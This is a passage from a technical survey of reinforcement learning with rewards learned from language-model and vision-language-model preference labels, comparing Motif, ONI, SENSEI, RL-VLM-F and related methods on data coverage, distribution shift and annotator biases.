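One call that ranks five images orders all ten pairs. The ten answers aren't independent, because A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C. Five images have 120 possible orders, so a ranking gives at most log₂ 120, or about 6.9, times as much information as one answer about a pair. That would still justify the extra computation needed to process more images.

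Katkuri and colleagues compared the methods on three MetaWorld tasks. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. After 9,000 steps of exploration without labels, the system requested labels for four pairs or groups of images every 500 steps. A variant split each ranking into pairs and trained on them with Bradley–Terry. The success rates below are averages over five runs.

| Feedback | Calls per run | Pairs settled | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
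|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one call each | 728 | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, two calls each (RL-VLM-F) | 1,456 | 728 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of 3 | 728 | 2,184 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 4 | 728 | 4,368 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 5 | 728 | 7,280 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 728 | 2,184 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 728 | 4,368 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
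| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 728 | 7,280 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| True reward | 0 | None | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The rankings gave preferences for up to ten times as many pairs but did not consistently improve results. They did worse on the drawer and better on the door, where the best ranking reached a 54% success rate against 39% for pairs. Results varied so much between runs that most of these differences could be due to chance. For example, the five runs with single-call pairs had success rates of 0%, 0%, 75%, 20% and 100% on the door.

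The prompt may have wasted some of the extra information by requiring a complete ranking, which made the annotator guess between images that looked almost the same. RL-VLM-F lets the annotator express no preference and discards pairs for which it does. However, RL-VLM-F's second call no longer gave a clear advantage, which suggests that newer models may not need a separate analysis step.

Choosing better images looks more promising than adding more of them to each question. In a small test on the drawer task, Katkuri and colleagues asked for one ranking of three images every 500 steps, or 182 calls per run. The success rate averaged 27% over three runs when the images were drawn at random, and 93% when they were chosen to show different stages of progress. Three runs aren't many, but the gap is large and has a plausible explanation, since two nearly identical pictures of a closed drawer give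 the annotator little to judge.

In another test on the door task, this time with the varied images, requesting five rankings every 500 steps instead of one raised the average from 25% to 62%. Most of that gain came from a single run that went from 0% to 100%, while another stayed at 10%, so this is weaker evidence that the extra calls were worth the money.

### The price of human labels

Humans could label the pairs instead of a language model. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost $36, which works out at 0.72 cents and about 3.6 seconds per label. At that rate, Motif's 500,000 pairs would cost $3,600 and take one person about 500 hours. This estimate is low because it uses the 2017 US minimum wage and leaves out recruitment, training and checking. The labelers would also have to know NetHack.

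Llama 2 did the same work in about 360 GPU-hours, so it was cheaper than human labeling if a GPU cost less than $10 an hour. V100s usually rent for much less. The saving grows when researchers revise the instructions and label the pairs again. Klissarov and colleagues published eight sets of labels for the same pairs, which would have taken people at least 4,000 hours and cost at least $28,800.

The language model's speed is an even greater advantage in an online system. About 40 people would have to answer questions without a break to match ONI's 810,000 labels in 20 hours. But if a classifier needs only 8,100 labels, one person could supply them in about eight hours for about $58. Human labels may therefore be affordable for a single agent with a single goal, although somebody would have to be available while the agent trains.

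## Whether a reward learned in advance still fits the agent it trains

Sharing one set of labels among several agents saves money only if the reward still suits the agents that train on it. As an agent improves, it will reach events that are absent from the labelled data, and a fixed reward model has to extrapolate to them. This mismatch between a model's training data and the data it is later applied to is called distribution shift.

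How much harm the mismatch does depends on coverage. Suppose caption c makes up a share μ(c) of the labelled data and a share d(c) of the agent's experience, and let e(c) be the size of the error in its reward. Then

$$\sum_c d(c)\,e(c) \;\le\; C \sum_c \mu(c)\,e(c), \qquad C = \max_c \frac{d(c)}{\mu(c)}$$

The left side is the average error on the agent's experience, and the sum on the right is the average error on the labelled data. Theorists call C a concentrability coefficient. If captions from the second dungeon level make up 1% of the labelled data but 40% of the agent's experience, C is at least 40. An average error of 0.5 on those captions adds only 0.005 to the average error on the labelled data but 0.2 to the average error on the agent's experience. Motif checked its reward model on held-out pairs from the same stored games, which can't reveal this problem.

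### Labels from a beginner

Christiano and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a variant named "no online queries", in which they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The comparisons came from a program with access to the true reward, so mistaken answers can't explain why the agents did poorly. In Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, the agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

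An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so the clips used to train the reward model would have included many lost points and very few won ones. This fits the researchers' explanation that the model had captured only part of the true reward. They concluded that feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns.

That conclusion is broader than the test supports. The Pong labels covered agents that could barely play, whereas Motif's covered agents at every stage of training. The test is good evidence against labelling only play from early in training, but one round of labels on more varied play might have been enough.

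### Preferences in place of the count

A later experiment in NetHack comes closer to Motif. In their 2024 study of language models as players and judges, Klissarov and colleagues tried to do without the episodic count, which is easy to compute for printed messages but hard to define in many other environments. They showed the language model pairs of sequences of observations instead of pairs of single observations, and changed the prompt to discourage sequences with a lot of repetition. (For this experiment the appendix prints the standard NetHack prompt, word for word, so anyone repeating it would have to reconstruct the added instruction.)

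The agent did about as well as one that used the count when its labels were collected during training, but its performance collapsed when they were collected in advance. It did equally badly when the reward depended only on the current observation, so the method needed both online labels and a reward that depended on history.

Both failures make sense if the new reward has to replace the count and fall as an event repeats. A message about a helmet looks the same on its first and its fiftieth appearance, so a reward that depends only on the current observation can't fall with repetition. A reward that depends on a sequence can, but its training data must include the kinds of repetition the agent later discovers. Stored games contain other agents' loops, and if the new agent finds a different loop that the frozen reward model rates highly, no later label will correct the rating. The paper gives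 a less specific explanation, that the policy probably changes too often for labels collected in advance to remain suitable.

Motif's count avoids this weakness because it shrinks the reward for any repeated message, including one that no language model has judged. So although Motif's reward model is frozen, the reward its agent receives still responds to what the agent does. The collapse is therefore strong evidence that a frozen model can't replace the count, but much weaker evidence against using the two together, since the count-based agent did as well in this experiment as the agent with online labels.

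### The argument that a fixed heuristic goes stale

Klissarov and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for updating the reward. It uses the framework from earlier in which an estimate h of future value lets the agent look fewer steps ahead. They split the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_0}\!\left[V^* - V^{\pi}\right] = c_1\,\mathbb{E}_{D_0}\!\left[\tilde V^* - \tilde V^{\pi}\right] + c_2\,\mathbb{E}_{D^{\pi}}\!\left[\tilde V^* - \tilde V^{\pi}\right] + c_3\,\mathbb{E}_{D^{\pi}}\!\left[h - \tilde V^*\right]$$

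V* is the best achievable value and V^π is the current policy's value. A tilde marks the same quantity in the reshaped problem with the shorter horizon. D₀ is the initial data set, D^π is the data the current policy generates, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are nonnegative constants.

The last term measures how far h overestimates the best achievable value, averaged over the states the current policy visits. Those states change as the policy improves, so an h fitted to D₀ and then frozen may be accurate on D₀ but too high in the states the agent now visits. The paper calls such a heuristic "stale" and names Motif as a method with this problem.

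The formula requires h to be accurate on D^π, but updating h is only one way to achieve that. Another is to fit h from the start to data broad enough to include D^π, which keeps the last term small without any updates.

The same paper found that the language model's preferences agreed better with the value functions of well-trained agents than with those of beginners, so its preferences seem to become more suitable as the agent improves. However, the small network trained to reproduce those preferences may stop fitting the agent, because it learned only from the captions in its training data.

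### Why Motif's frozen reward held up

Motif's results suggest that this network can be fairly robust. Its agents lost little performance when Klissarov and colleagues cut the 500,000 pairs to about 100,000 by removing the best games, or both the best and the worst. Performance collapsed when only a few tens of thousands of pairs were left.

The number of pairs falls quickly because a pair is kept only if both of its observations are. Removing the top and bottom 25% of games leaves about half the observations and therefore about a quarter of the pairs, or 125,000. Removing the top and bottom 35% leaves about 30% of the observations but only 9% of the pairs, or 45,000. A control that discarded pairs at random until 45,000 remained would show whether the collapse came from having fewer pairs or from the narrower range of play.

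ONI's classifier still worked with about 8,100 labels from the agent's own games, far fewer than the number at which Motif failed. This suggests that the relevance of the labels matters more than their number. But the two systems also differ in their questions, prompts and language models, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

Motif's reward model takes only the message as input, so the stored data have to cover the messages the agent will see, but not every situation in which it will see them. Data from an agent that never scores more than 700 points will still usually include messages about opening doors, finding hidden passages and killing newts.

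The choice of tasks matters here because they all take place at the very beginning of NetHack. An agent can improve a great deal on them, fighting better, surviving longer and exploring more thoroughly, while nearly everything it does produces a message that weaker agents also produced.

MaestroMotif's tasks took agents further into the game, to shops, altars and the Gnomish Mines, and the system needed recordings of human play as well as a Motif agent's games. This is consistent with coverage having been easier for Motif because its agents played in the early game. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because MaestroMotif also differed from Motif in its annotator, its inputs and its use of skills. Still, the early-game setting probably explains a good part of Motif's tolerance for poor data.

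### How often ONI labels the blank message

Labelling the agent's own experience doesn't guarantee good coverage either, because the system still has to choose which captions to label. When Zheng and colleagues removed repeated captions from ONI-ranking's list, the agent failed to learn. They suspected that the caption pairs contained too few blank messages.

The blank message was certainly rare. The system drew uniformly from about 70,000 distinct captions, so the chance of drawing the blank one was about 14 in a million. Yet 80% to 90% of NetHack screens are blank in this sense. Taking 85% as typical, the blank message was about 60,000 times as common in the agent's experience as in the labelled data. A pair contains two draws, so if the system labelled 400,000 pairs from the full list, the blank message would appear in only about 11 of them. (It would have appeared more often near the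 start of the run, when the list was shorter.)

That could easily make the reward for the blank message unreliable, but it is less clear why this would stop the agent from learning. The reward is divided by the cube of the episodic count, which soon reaches the hundreds, so blank screens can contribute almost nothing directly.

A more likely route is ONI-ranking's cutoff at the running mean of its rewards, which can let one poorly estimated caption erase the rewards for many well-estimated ones. Suppose blank screens make up 85% of messages and should get a reward of 0, while the other messages average 1. The mean should then be 0.15. If the reward model wrongly gives blank screens 1.5, the mean rises to about 1.43, and a useful event with a raw reward of 1.2 falls below the cutoff and gets no reward.

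ONI-classification fits this explanation. It also keeps only one copy of each caption, and it learns well. A single "not helpful" label sets the blank message's target at 0, whereas a comparison sets the target only relative to another caption. The classifier's threshold is fixed at 0.5 and doesn't move with the mean. A useful test would be to remove every repeated caption except the blank one and see whether ONI-ranking recovers.

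Motif's data set avoided the problem without copying the natural frequencies. At most 10% of its pairs had identical messages, so the blank message made up at most about 32% of its observations. That may be well below the message's share of an agent's screens, but it is enough to place the message accurately.

### What the theory requires

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) worked out when a fixed set of comparisons is enough in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that a suitably pessimistic algorithm can do nearly as well as any target policy that the data cover. Many reward functions may fit the labels reasonably well, and the algorithm chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. This keeps the policy from seeking out an event that the data barely cover merely because one reward function overrates it.

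Motif has no such safeguard, because it trains a single network and uses that network's outputs. Its data therefore have to cover both good play and the bad play that an overrated message might encourage. The cut at the median offers some protection by removing the lower half of the rewards, but it doesn't reduce the reward for an overrated message.

Comparison labels also require pairs that connect different groups of events, because they determine only differences between rewards. Suppose the labelled pairs compare doors with walls, and altars with shops, but never compare across the two groups. Adding 10 to the rewards for altars and shops would leave the predicted probabilities for all the labelled pairs unchanged. The network will still rank an altar against a door, perhaps because of words the captions share, but there is no label to check that ranking against. A system that labels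 only recent events risks the same gap between old and new captions. ONI-ranking reduces this risk by drawing pairs from the whole run.

The best theoretical case for labelling once comes from a companion paper by the same group, *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their method first explores the environment without any labels. It then selects varied pairs of trajectories (complete sequences of play), requests all the comparisons in one round, fits the reward and computes a policy. In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum of known features,

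$$r(\tau) = \theta \cdot \phi(\tau)$$

where φ(τ) lists the features of trajectory τ and θ holds the unknown weights. Comparing A with B gives information about θ only along the difference φ(A) − φ(B). The exploration therefore has to produce pairs whose differences cover every direction that could affect the choice of policy.

After the unlabelled exploration, a single round of labels is enough to find a nearly optimal policy. The number of comparisons depends on the number of features and the accuracy required. It doesn't grow with the complexity of the environment's dynamics, because the method deals with those during exploration.

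This result counters the claim that a reward must always change with the policy, but its proof assumes conditions that NetHack doesn't meet: known features, an annotator whose errors follow the assumed statistical model, and exploration that reaches everything relevant. Thorough exploration is the hardest of these to achieve in a game with more than fifty levels, and poor exploration is a large part of why researchers wanted a language model's help.

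### SENSEI explores first and labels once

SENSEI follows nearly the same schedule. An agent called Plan2Explore first gathers images by seeking situations where its predictions are uncertain. GPT-4 then compares pairs of these images, and a reward model learns from its answers. In the paper's experiments, the exploring agent took 500,000 steps in MiniHack, a set of small tasks built on NetHack, and a million in Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk.

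The reward model then stays fixed, and GPT-4 never labels anything the new agent does. SENSEI also trains a second network to predict the reward from the agent's internal model of its environment. That network keeps learning, but its targets come from the fixed reward model.

SENSEI has no episodic count. It discourages repetition with a bonus that the agent earns where eight small networks disagree about what will happen next. The bonus shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with a situation. In the MiniHack task with a key and a locked room, the learned reward dominates until it enters the top 10% of its recent values, and then the bonus for disagreement dominates. The agent therefore goes to an interesting place and experiments there. SENSEI keeps re-estimating the cutoff, so the learned reward needed for this switch rises as the agent improves.

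Without the bonus, agents often picked up the key but didn't explore enough to find the door. So, as in Motif, the frozen reward depends on a second component that adapts to the agent.

The Robodesk experiments also give some of the most direct evidence about how the source of the data matters. The researchers used a hand-written program instead of GPT-4 to judge which images were interesting in two sets of exploration data. One set came from Plan2Explore, which mostly stretched the robot's arm and sometimes pushed a sliding cabinet or an upright block. The other came from CEE-US, an explorer that received the objects' exact positions and handled the objects in more complex ways.

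The new agents inherited these habits. With Plan2Explore's data, the agent concentrated on the cabinet and the upright block, while with the richer data it interacted more with the ball, the flat block and the drawer. Each result comes from three runs, and the two versions used slightly different settings for combining the rewards. Even so, the same annotator led to noticeably different behaviour depending on which data it had judged.

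Even with a frozen reward, every version of SENSEI interacted with the objects more, on average, than Plan2Explore, the source of the data from which the reward was learned. *SENSEI* proposes labelling a finished agent's experience in a new round, so that each generation could reach more complex behaviour, but leaves this to future work. At the prices it reports, labelling 200,000 Robodesk pairs from two camera angles cost about $1,200, and another round would cost about the same. A few such rounds might give much of the benefit of online labels while keeping the reward fixed during each run.

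### Keeping the policy within the data

If new experience is expensive or dangerous to collect, a designer can instead keep the policy close to the labelled data. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts RL-VLM-F in this way. Offline RL-VLM-F takes a fixed set of recorded robot movements, fits a reward model to a vision-language model's comparisons and uses it to give every recorded step a reward. The policy then learns from the same recordings.

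The learning algorithm, implicit Q-learning, estimates the value of the actions in the recordings and makes the policy favour the better ones. The policy is unlikely to take actions that the data don't contain, so it should rarely reach places where the reward model has to extrapolate. However, the policy can't explore, so while it may combine good parts of different recordings, it can't find a useful movement that none of them includes.

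Venkataraman and colleagues tested the system on recordings from random, partly trained and expert policies. Random recordings often worked better than those from partly trained policies, and they attribute this to the random recordings' wider coverage. The numbers below are success rates for the drawer and soccer tasks and total rewards for the other two. Higher is better for both measures.

| Task | Learned reward, random data | Learned reward, partly trained data | True reward, random data | True reward, partly trained data |
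|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Soccer | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Straighten rope | 16.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 14.3 |
| Balance pole | −213 | −145 | −94 | −99 |

Random data also gave better results with the true reward, which needs no labels, so wider coverage probably helped the policy more than it helped the reward model. In these simulations, the researchers also reused preference labels from RL-VLM-F, whose agent had collected its images online. The simulations provide useful evidence about learning a policy from fixed data, but they don't test a reward model whose labels come from that same data.

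In the experiment on a physical robot, the robot had to pull a sleeve up a person's arm. It learned from 485 attempts, including failures, recorded with real people in an earlier study. GPT-4o compared 4,000 pairs of images from these recordings. The researchers then tested the policy on two arms that weren't in the recordings, with three garments and five trials per garment.

On a manikin's arm, the policy and one that imitated the recordings each covered about 90% of the arm's length. On a robot arm, whose shape was much less like a person's, the policy covered 83% and the imitating policy covered 32%. The imitating policy kept moving forward instead of following the direction of the forearm, and the garment often got stuck there.

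This is encouraging for fixed rewards, because the system improved on flawed data and coped with an unfamiliar arm. But the system was compared with imitation, so the result doesn't show how the policy would have done with online labels. Collecting those would have required the robot to practise on people while it was still learning.

### Online and offline preferences in language-model training

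Klissarov and colleagues cite two larger-scale chatbot projects, *Constitutional AI* and Meta's Llama 2, as evidence that online preferences can work better. *Constitutional AI* is poor evidence for this, because Bai and colleagues finished their preference model before reinforcement learning began.

*Llama 2* is a better example. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) collected human comparisons in weekly batches, using their latest chat models to write the responses, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those it learned from. This is the same coverage problem. Their remedy falls between learning a reward in advance and learning it online, since they kept the reward fixed during each round of training and collected fresh labels between rounds. They didn't run a controlled comparison with a reward model that they never updated.

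More recent experiments are better controlled, but most vary the source of the responses, not the reward. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems and open-ended instructions. In the offline condition, the model generated all the responses before training. In the others, the current model generated new responses, either continuously or after an occasional update. Both did much better than offline training, and they performed about equally well.

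The rewards in that study came from an answer checker for mathematics and a fixed reward model for the open-ended instructions. The study therefore shows the value of fresh experience, which Motif's agents already get by playing their own games, but it isn't evidence that the reward itself has to change. The success of occasional updates suggests that a system that refreshes its labels may not need to do so continuously.

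*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to learning a reward in advance. It compares training a language model directly on a fixed set of preferences with fitting a reward model to the same preferences and using it to judge the language model's new responses. The second method worked better, although it had no additional human labels. The paper's best-supported explanation is that a rule for judging responses is often simpler than a rule for writing them, so the judging rule can be learned from limited data. Motif's designers relied on a similar idea when they had a language model judge and another network act.

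Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) changed the reward itself in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Their reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for grading a response. During training, a language model compared responses from the current policy with responses from a reference policy and used the differences to write new criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over training with a fixed rubric. Of these language-model studies, this one is closest to ONI, because the annotator responds to what the current policy has begun to do. Since the new criteria were added to the original ones, part of the gain may come from a longer rubric rather than from writing the criteria during training.

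## How the language model's errors and biases enter the reward

The annotator can misjudge some events even when the labelled data cover every event an agent will encounter. The reward model learns about good play only from the labels, so it learns these mistakes too.

Motif's published rankings probably contain an error. Klissarov and colleagues list "The black naga hatchling bites!" among the most preferred messages, along with "The door opens." and "You kill the newt!", even though a bite hurts the character. Llama 2 may have read the message as a sign of combat, which the default prompt encourages by mentioning killing monsters. Or Llama 2's labels may have been sensible, and the reward model may have overrated the bite because the wording resembles "You hit the black naga hatchling!", which is also on the list. We can't tell from the ranking which explanation is right, and there was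 no set of correct labels for NetHack messages to check Llama 2 against.

The effect on behaviour depends on how many messages share the error. Suppose the bite has a normalised reward of 1. With Motif's weight of 0.1 and the division by the episodic count, the agent can collect at most about 0.12 from that message in a game, however often the hatchling bites. But jackals and giant rats have their own bite messages, and each gives the full reward the first time it appears, so the count does much less to limit an error shared by many messages. In this case the harm is probably small, because the mistaken reward for being bitten and the sensible reward for killing monsters both lead the agent into fights.

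With a fixed reward, a mistake in the language model's labels affects every agent trained on them. Training ten agents with different seeds shows how much policy learning varies, but it doesn't reveal an error that all ten share.

### Errors that more labels remove

Suppose an annotator picks the worse of two events in 20% of its answers, and the mistakes are independent. A majority vote soon gets the pair right. If it picks the worse event 60% of the time, more labels make the wrong result more certain:

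| Number of labels for the pair | Chance of a wrong majority at a 20% error rate | Chance of a wrong majority at a 60% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 85% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 20% error rate gives a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, in the right direction. Random mistakes therefore make a preference look weaker than it is but don't reverse it.

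Asking a language model the same question 25 times would mostly repeat any mistake, because Klissarov and colleagues sampled Llama 2's replies at a temperature of 0.1, at which a model nearly always gives the same answer. Motif relies instead on the variety of its pairs to limit the effect of errors. Its data compare a message about a door, for example, with many other messages, and these comparisons can outweigh one odd answer but not a mistake that recurs whenever the message appears.

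This distinction helps with order effects. Language models that compare two texts often favour one position, such as whichever text comes first. The Motif paper reports no test in which the annotator saw the same pair in both orders, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Random ordering makes it fairly harmless, though. Let g be the true reward gap between A and B, and let b be the advantage of coming first. If each event comes first half the time, the annotator prefers A with probability

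$$P(A \succ B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(g+b)}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-(g-b)}}\right]$$

which is above one half whenever g is positive. With g = 1 and b = 1, the fitted gap is 0.80. With b = 3 it is only 0.20, but A still ranks higher. A system that always put the agent's newest event second would lose this protection, because the position bias would become a bias for or against new events. ONI-ranking avoids that by drawing both captions at random.

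### Length and vague captions

Random ordering does nothing about a preference for longer messages, because a caption has the same length in either position. If ℓ is the length of a caption and c is the strength of the bias, the annotator's choices follow

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[(r(A)+c\,\ell_A)-(r(B)+c\,\ell_B)\right]}}$$

The reward model can fit these labels perfectly by learning r + cℓ instead of r. It will also predict held-out labels well, since they contain the same bias, so collecting more data or checking the validation loss would not reveal the problem.

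Klissarov and colleagues warned that Motif's preference for longer messages might make the reward worse, but they didn't measure the effect. Among the messages they published, the two longest in the top group are questions about whether to eat a corpse, which isn't an obvious sign of progress. But the longest message in either group, a threat about a spanking, is near the bottom, so length isn't the only factor.

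A bias toward long messages could matter more than its size suggests because NetHack sometimes joins several messages together, and each combination has its own episodic count. An agent could therefore keep earning reward by producing long, varied messages. With a frozen reward model, a researcher could check for the bias before training the agent by plotting reward against message length. Subtracting the part of the reward that length explains would be a crude correction, since some messages are long because they report more.

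Vague captions are harder to judge because they omit facts needed to choose correctly. In one comparison between a blank message and "It's solid stone.", Llama 2 gave no preference, and its response listed the character's surroundings, inventory and current floor as information that would help. It also misread the message as meaning that the character was standing on a stone floor, but the game prints it when the character bumps into a wall. Several of Motif's lowest-rated messages, such as "You miss it." and "It hits!", have a similar problem. NetHack uses "it" for a creature the character can't see, so the annotator can't tell whether the creature is a rat or something deadly.

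The message "In what direction?" is vague in another way. It is at the top of the published lists of messages whose rank rose most under Motif's gold-collecting and descending prompts. The game shows this message after the player chooses an action that needs a direction, such as opening or kicking. Klissarov and colleagues connect it with doors, but the agent earns the reward for starting the action, whatever direction it chooses next and whether or not a door is there.

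More labels can improve the estimate of a vague caption's average value, but they can't supply the context the caption leaves out. MaestroMotif dealt with this by showing its annotator the character's statistics as well as the messages.

### How accurate image labels are

Simulated robot tasks have a known reward, so researchers can check an annotator's answers against it. For RL-VLM-F, Wang and colleagues sorted pairs of images into ten groups by the difference in task progress between the two images. On every task, the vision-language model gave more correct labels than incorrect ones. As the difference grew, accuracy generally rose and the share of "no preference" answers fell. The pattern was clearest for balancing a pole, opening a drawer and pushing a football into a goal.

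The model's mistakes are concentrated among similar images, and confusing two nearly equal states does little harm. But progress near the end of a task may depend on such small differences. Wang and colleagues plotted the learned reward along an expert's successful attempt at three robot-arm tasks. The reward was noisy, with many small dips, but on two of the three it was highest when the task was most complete. It was accurate enough to train successful policies. Asking the model to score each image worked less well. On the drawer task, it gave most images a 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 throughout.

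Accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary camera images, because Wang and colleagues made the robot arm transparent in the images for these tasks so that the annotator could concentrate on the object. The accuracy measurements also count disagreement with the known reward as an error, though the known reward is itself imperfect. In the task of sweeping a cube into a hole, it includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary. Agents trained on the vision-language model's labels did better on this task than agents trained on labels from the known reward, so some of the labels counted as errors may have been better than the known reward's.

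The pattern also matters for choosing pairs in online learning. RL-VLM-F draws its images at random from the agent's stored experience, which mixes early failures with later successes. If a system compared only the newest images, the comparisons would get harder as the policy settled down, and the model would probably get more of them wrong.

### Goals, counts and rules the annotator doesn't know

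Some labels are poor because the annotator's prompt omits a necessary fact. When Dai and colleagues rebuilt Motif for their grid worlds, they withheld the agent's mission from the annotator, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In one published pair, the agent sees the same objects but does nothing in one case and tries to pick up an object in the other. The annotator's reply assumed that the task was to go somewhere and preferred doing nothing. If the mission had been to pick up that object, the label would have been backwards. In all, 78.8% of the replies referred to a goal or task that was not in the prompt, even though the annotator was allowed to call the two cases equal.

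The reward model trained on these labels scored 50.2%, or chance, on held-out preferences. (The paper's main text applies this figure to the labels, but its appendix attributes it to the reward model's predictions.) Wrong guesses about the goal don't fully explain the result, because an annotator that assumed the same wrong goal every time would produce bad but predictable labels. The annotator's assumptions may have changed from pair to pair, or the reward model may have lacked information that the labels depended on. Dai and colleagues describe a network that encodes observations and mention no input for the action. If the network had no such input, it would have to give both cases in the published pair the same reward, however many labels it was trained on.

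Motif's zero-knowledge prompt also leaves out the goal, yet it worked in NetHack. NetHack has one famous goal, which Llama 2 could describe, whereas the missions in the grid worlds vary. The chance-level reward didn't obviously ruin the agents' performance. They also received the task's own reward, and they succeeded in 12% and 18% of attempts in two sets of unfamiliar environments, compared with 1% and 3% for agents with a novelty bonus. The two kinds of agent used different networks, so the comparison doesn't show that the chance-level reward helped.

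An annotator that knows the goal can still mislabel a pair if it can't work out which option is closer to that goal. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, asked language models to compare two walks on a ten-by-ten grid, where the agent earns one point for every step on a goal square. The prompt included the goal, the rules and every position the agent visited. Four versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, still labelled the pairs poorly, mainly because they miscounted the steps on goal squares.

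GPT-4.1 answered correctly on all 100 pairs in a random sample, though its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. In a published sample response, ChatGPT uses a short Python program to count 68 visits in one walk and 71 in the other. Dong and colleagues credit the Python tool for the result, but they changed the model at the same time, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the tool contributed. Counting would matter for any system that replaced Motif's episodic count with preferences over sequences, because the annotator would have to notice how often an event repeats.

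In the version of Wordle with altered colours, the annotator's knowledge of the ordinary game misled it until hints in the prompt corrected the error. Klissarov and colleagues also measured the language model's perplexity on a description of each set of rules. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so a high value suggests unfamiliar material. The perplexity was 5.06 for the normal rules and 6.97 for the altered ones. This rise was modest given how much label quality fell, so low perplexity alone is weak evidence that an annotator understands a task.

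### Whether a larger annotator helps

Larger versions of Llama 2 gave Motif better results, but Zheng and colleagues found that the size of Llama 3.1 made no significant difference. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the only task on which researchers compared model sizes for both generations of Llama is the oracle task. That task is a poor test of label quality, since rewording the prompt alone changed the strategy that Motif's agents learned.

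If even the small Llama 3.1 has enough knowledge for early NetHack, a larger model adds little there. Size may matter deeper in the dungeon, where the messages are less familiar, but the Motif and ONI experiments didn't test that. Size doesn't prevent every kind of error, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also miscounted. Testing models on a few hundred pairs with known answers would be a better way to choose an annotator than comparing their parameter counts.

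### When the agent's behaviour selects the next labels

In ONI-ranking, unlike in Motif, a wrong label also affects which events the annotator sees next. If the annotator overrates an event, the agent seeks it out, and the event's caption becomes more common in the list from which the system draws pairs. The extra comparisons should correct a random error, but they will reinforce the error if the annotator consistently overrates the event. The agent has less reason to return to an underrated event, so that event is less likely to get extra comparisons. Random errors that underrate an event may therefore last longer than those that overrate it.

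ONI-retrieval and ONI-classification store one label for each caption and never ask the language model about it again, even if the agent sees the caption thousands of times, so a wrong label stays in place. In ONI-retrieval, if the language model wrongly labels a helpful caption 0, the agent gets no reward for it for the rest of the run. If it wrongly labels a useless caption 1, the agent gets the full reward the first time that caption appears in each game.

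ONI-classification can sometimes correct the language model's mistakes by generalising. If the label for killing a newt is wrong but dozens of labels for killing other monsters are right, the network may predict that the newt is worth killing. Early in a run, when the network has few other labels, it may spread the mistake to similar captions. Its final estimates were close to 0 or 1, which suggests that it follows the stored labels closely, including the wrong ones.

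Relabeling the 8,100 captions that bring the agent the most reward would take around 12 minutes at ONI's speed of about 11 captions a second. As with repeated questions in Motif, this would help only if the new answers could differ, perhaps because the prompt was reworded or a different model answered. Separate ONI runs collect separate labels, so chance mistakes should differ between seeds and add to the spread in the results, but a bias of the language model itself would recur in every run.

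### Letting the annotator abstain, and discounting odd labels

Klissarov and colleagues let Motif's annotator answer "None" to reduce mistaken labels. This works best when the annotator gives that answer whenever it is uncertain, as Llama 2 did with the blank message. But Motif treats "None" as a tie, so the reward for an event that the annotator couldn't judge moves towards that of the other event in the pair. RL-VLM-F discards such pairs, which loses data but avoids wrongly labelling the two as equal. The yes-or-no versions of ONI have no separate answer for uncertainty. Motif's threshold doesn't correct the rewards of events that the annotator confidently overrates.

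A noise-tolerant loss reduces the influence of labels that disagree strongly with the reward model's current ranking. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random is a simple version. With ε as the share of random answers, it replaces the predicted probability P with

$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

Under the ordinary loss, when a label contradicts a reward gap of 5, the gradient on that gap has a magnitude of 0.99. With ε = 0.1, the magnitude falls to 0.11. At a gap of 2, it falls only from 0.88 to 0.60, so such labels can still change the reward model's ranking where it is less certain.

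A loss that discounts labels that disagree with the reward model's current ranking is useful if that ranking is mostly right. If the annotator has a consistent bias, the reward model learns the bias, and the loss then discounts the occasional correct label. This danger is greater online, where a reward model trained on a few early labels could cause the loss to discount later, better ones. Motif uses the ordinary loss, and its stored labels don't change, so it would be easy to compare the two losses on them.

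### Adding selected human labels

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to decide which labels a person should check. Its system, PrefVLM, learns the reward online. The annotator is a vision-language model that measures how closely each image matches a description of the task, rather than answering questions. PrefVLM adds up these scores over each of two 50-step stretches to decide which stretch is better.

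The system then calculates −ln P for each label, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to that label. It accepts labels with low values, reverses labels with very high ones and treats the rest as uncertain. If the two thresholds were 2 and 4, it would accept a label with a probability above 0.14 and reverse one with a probability below 0.02. A person labels a random selection from the uncertain group. The lower threshold changes during training:

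$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t s$$

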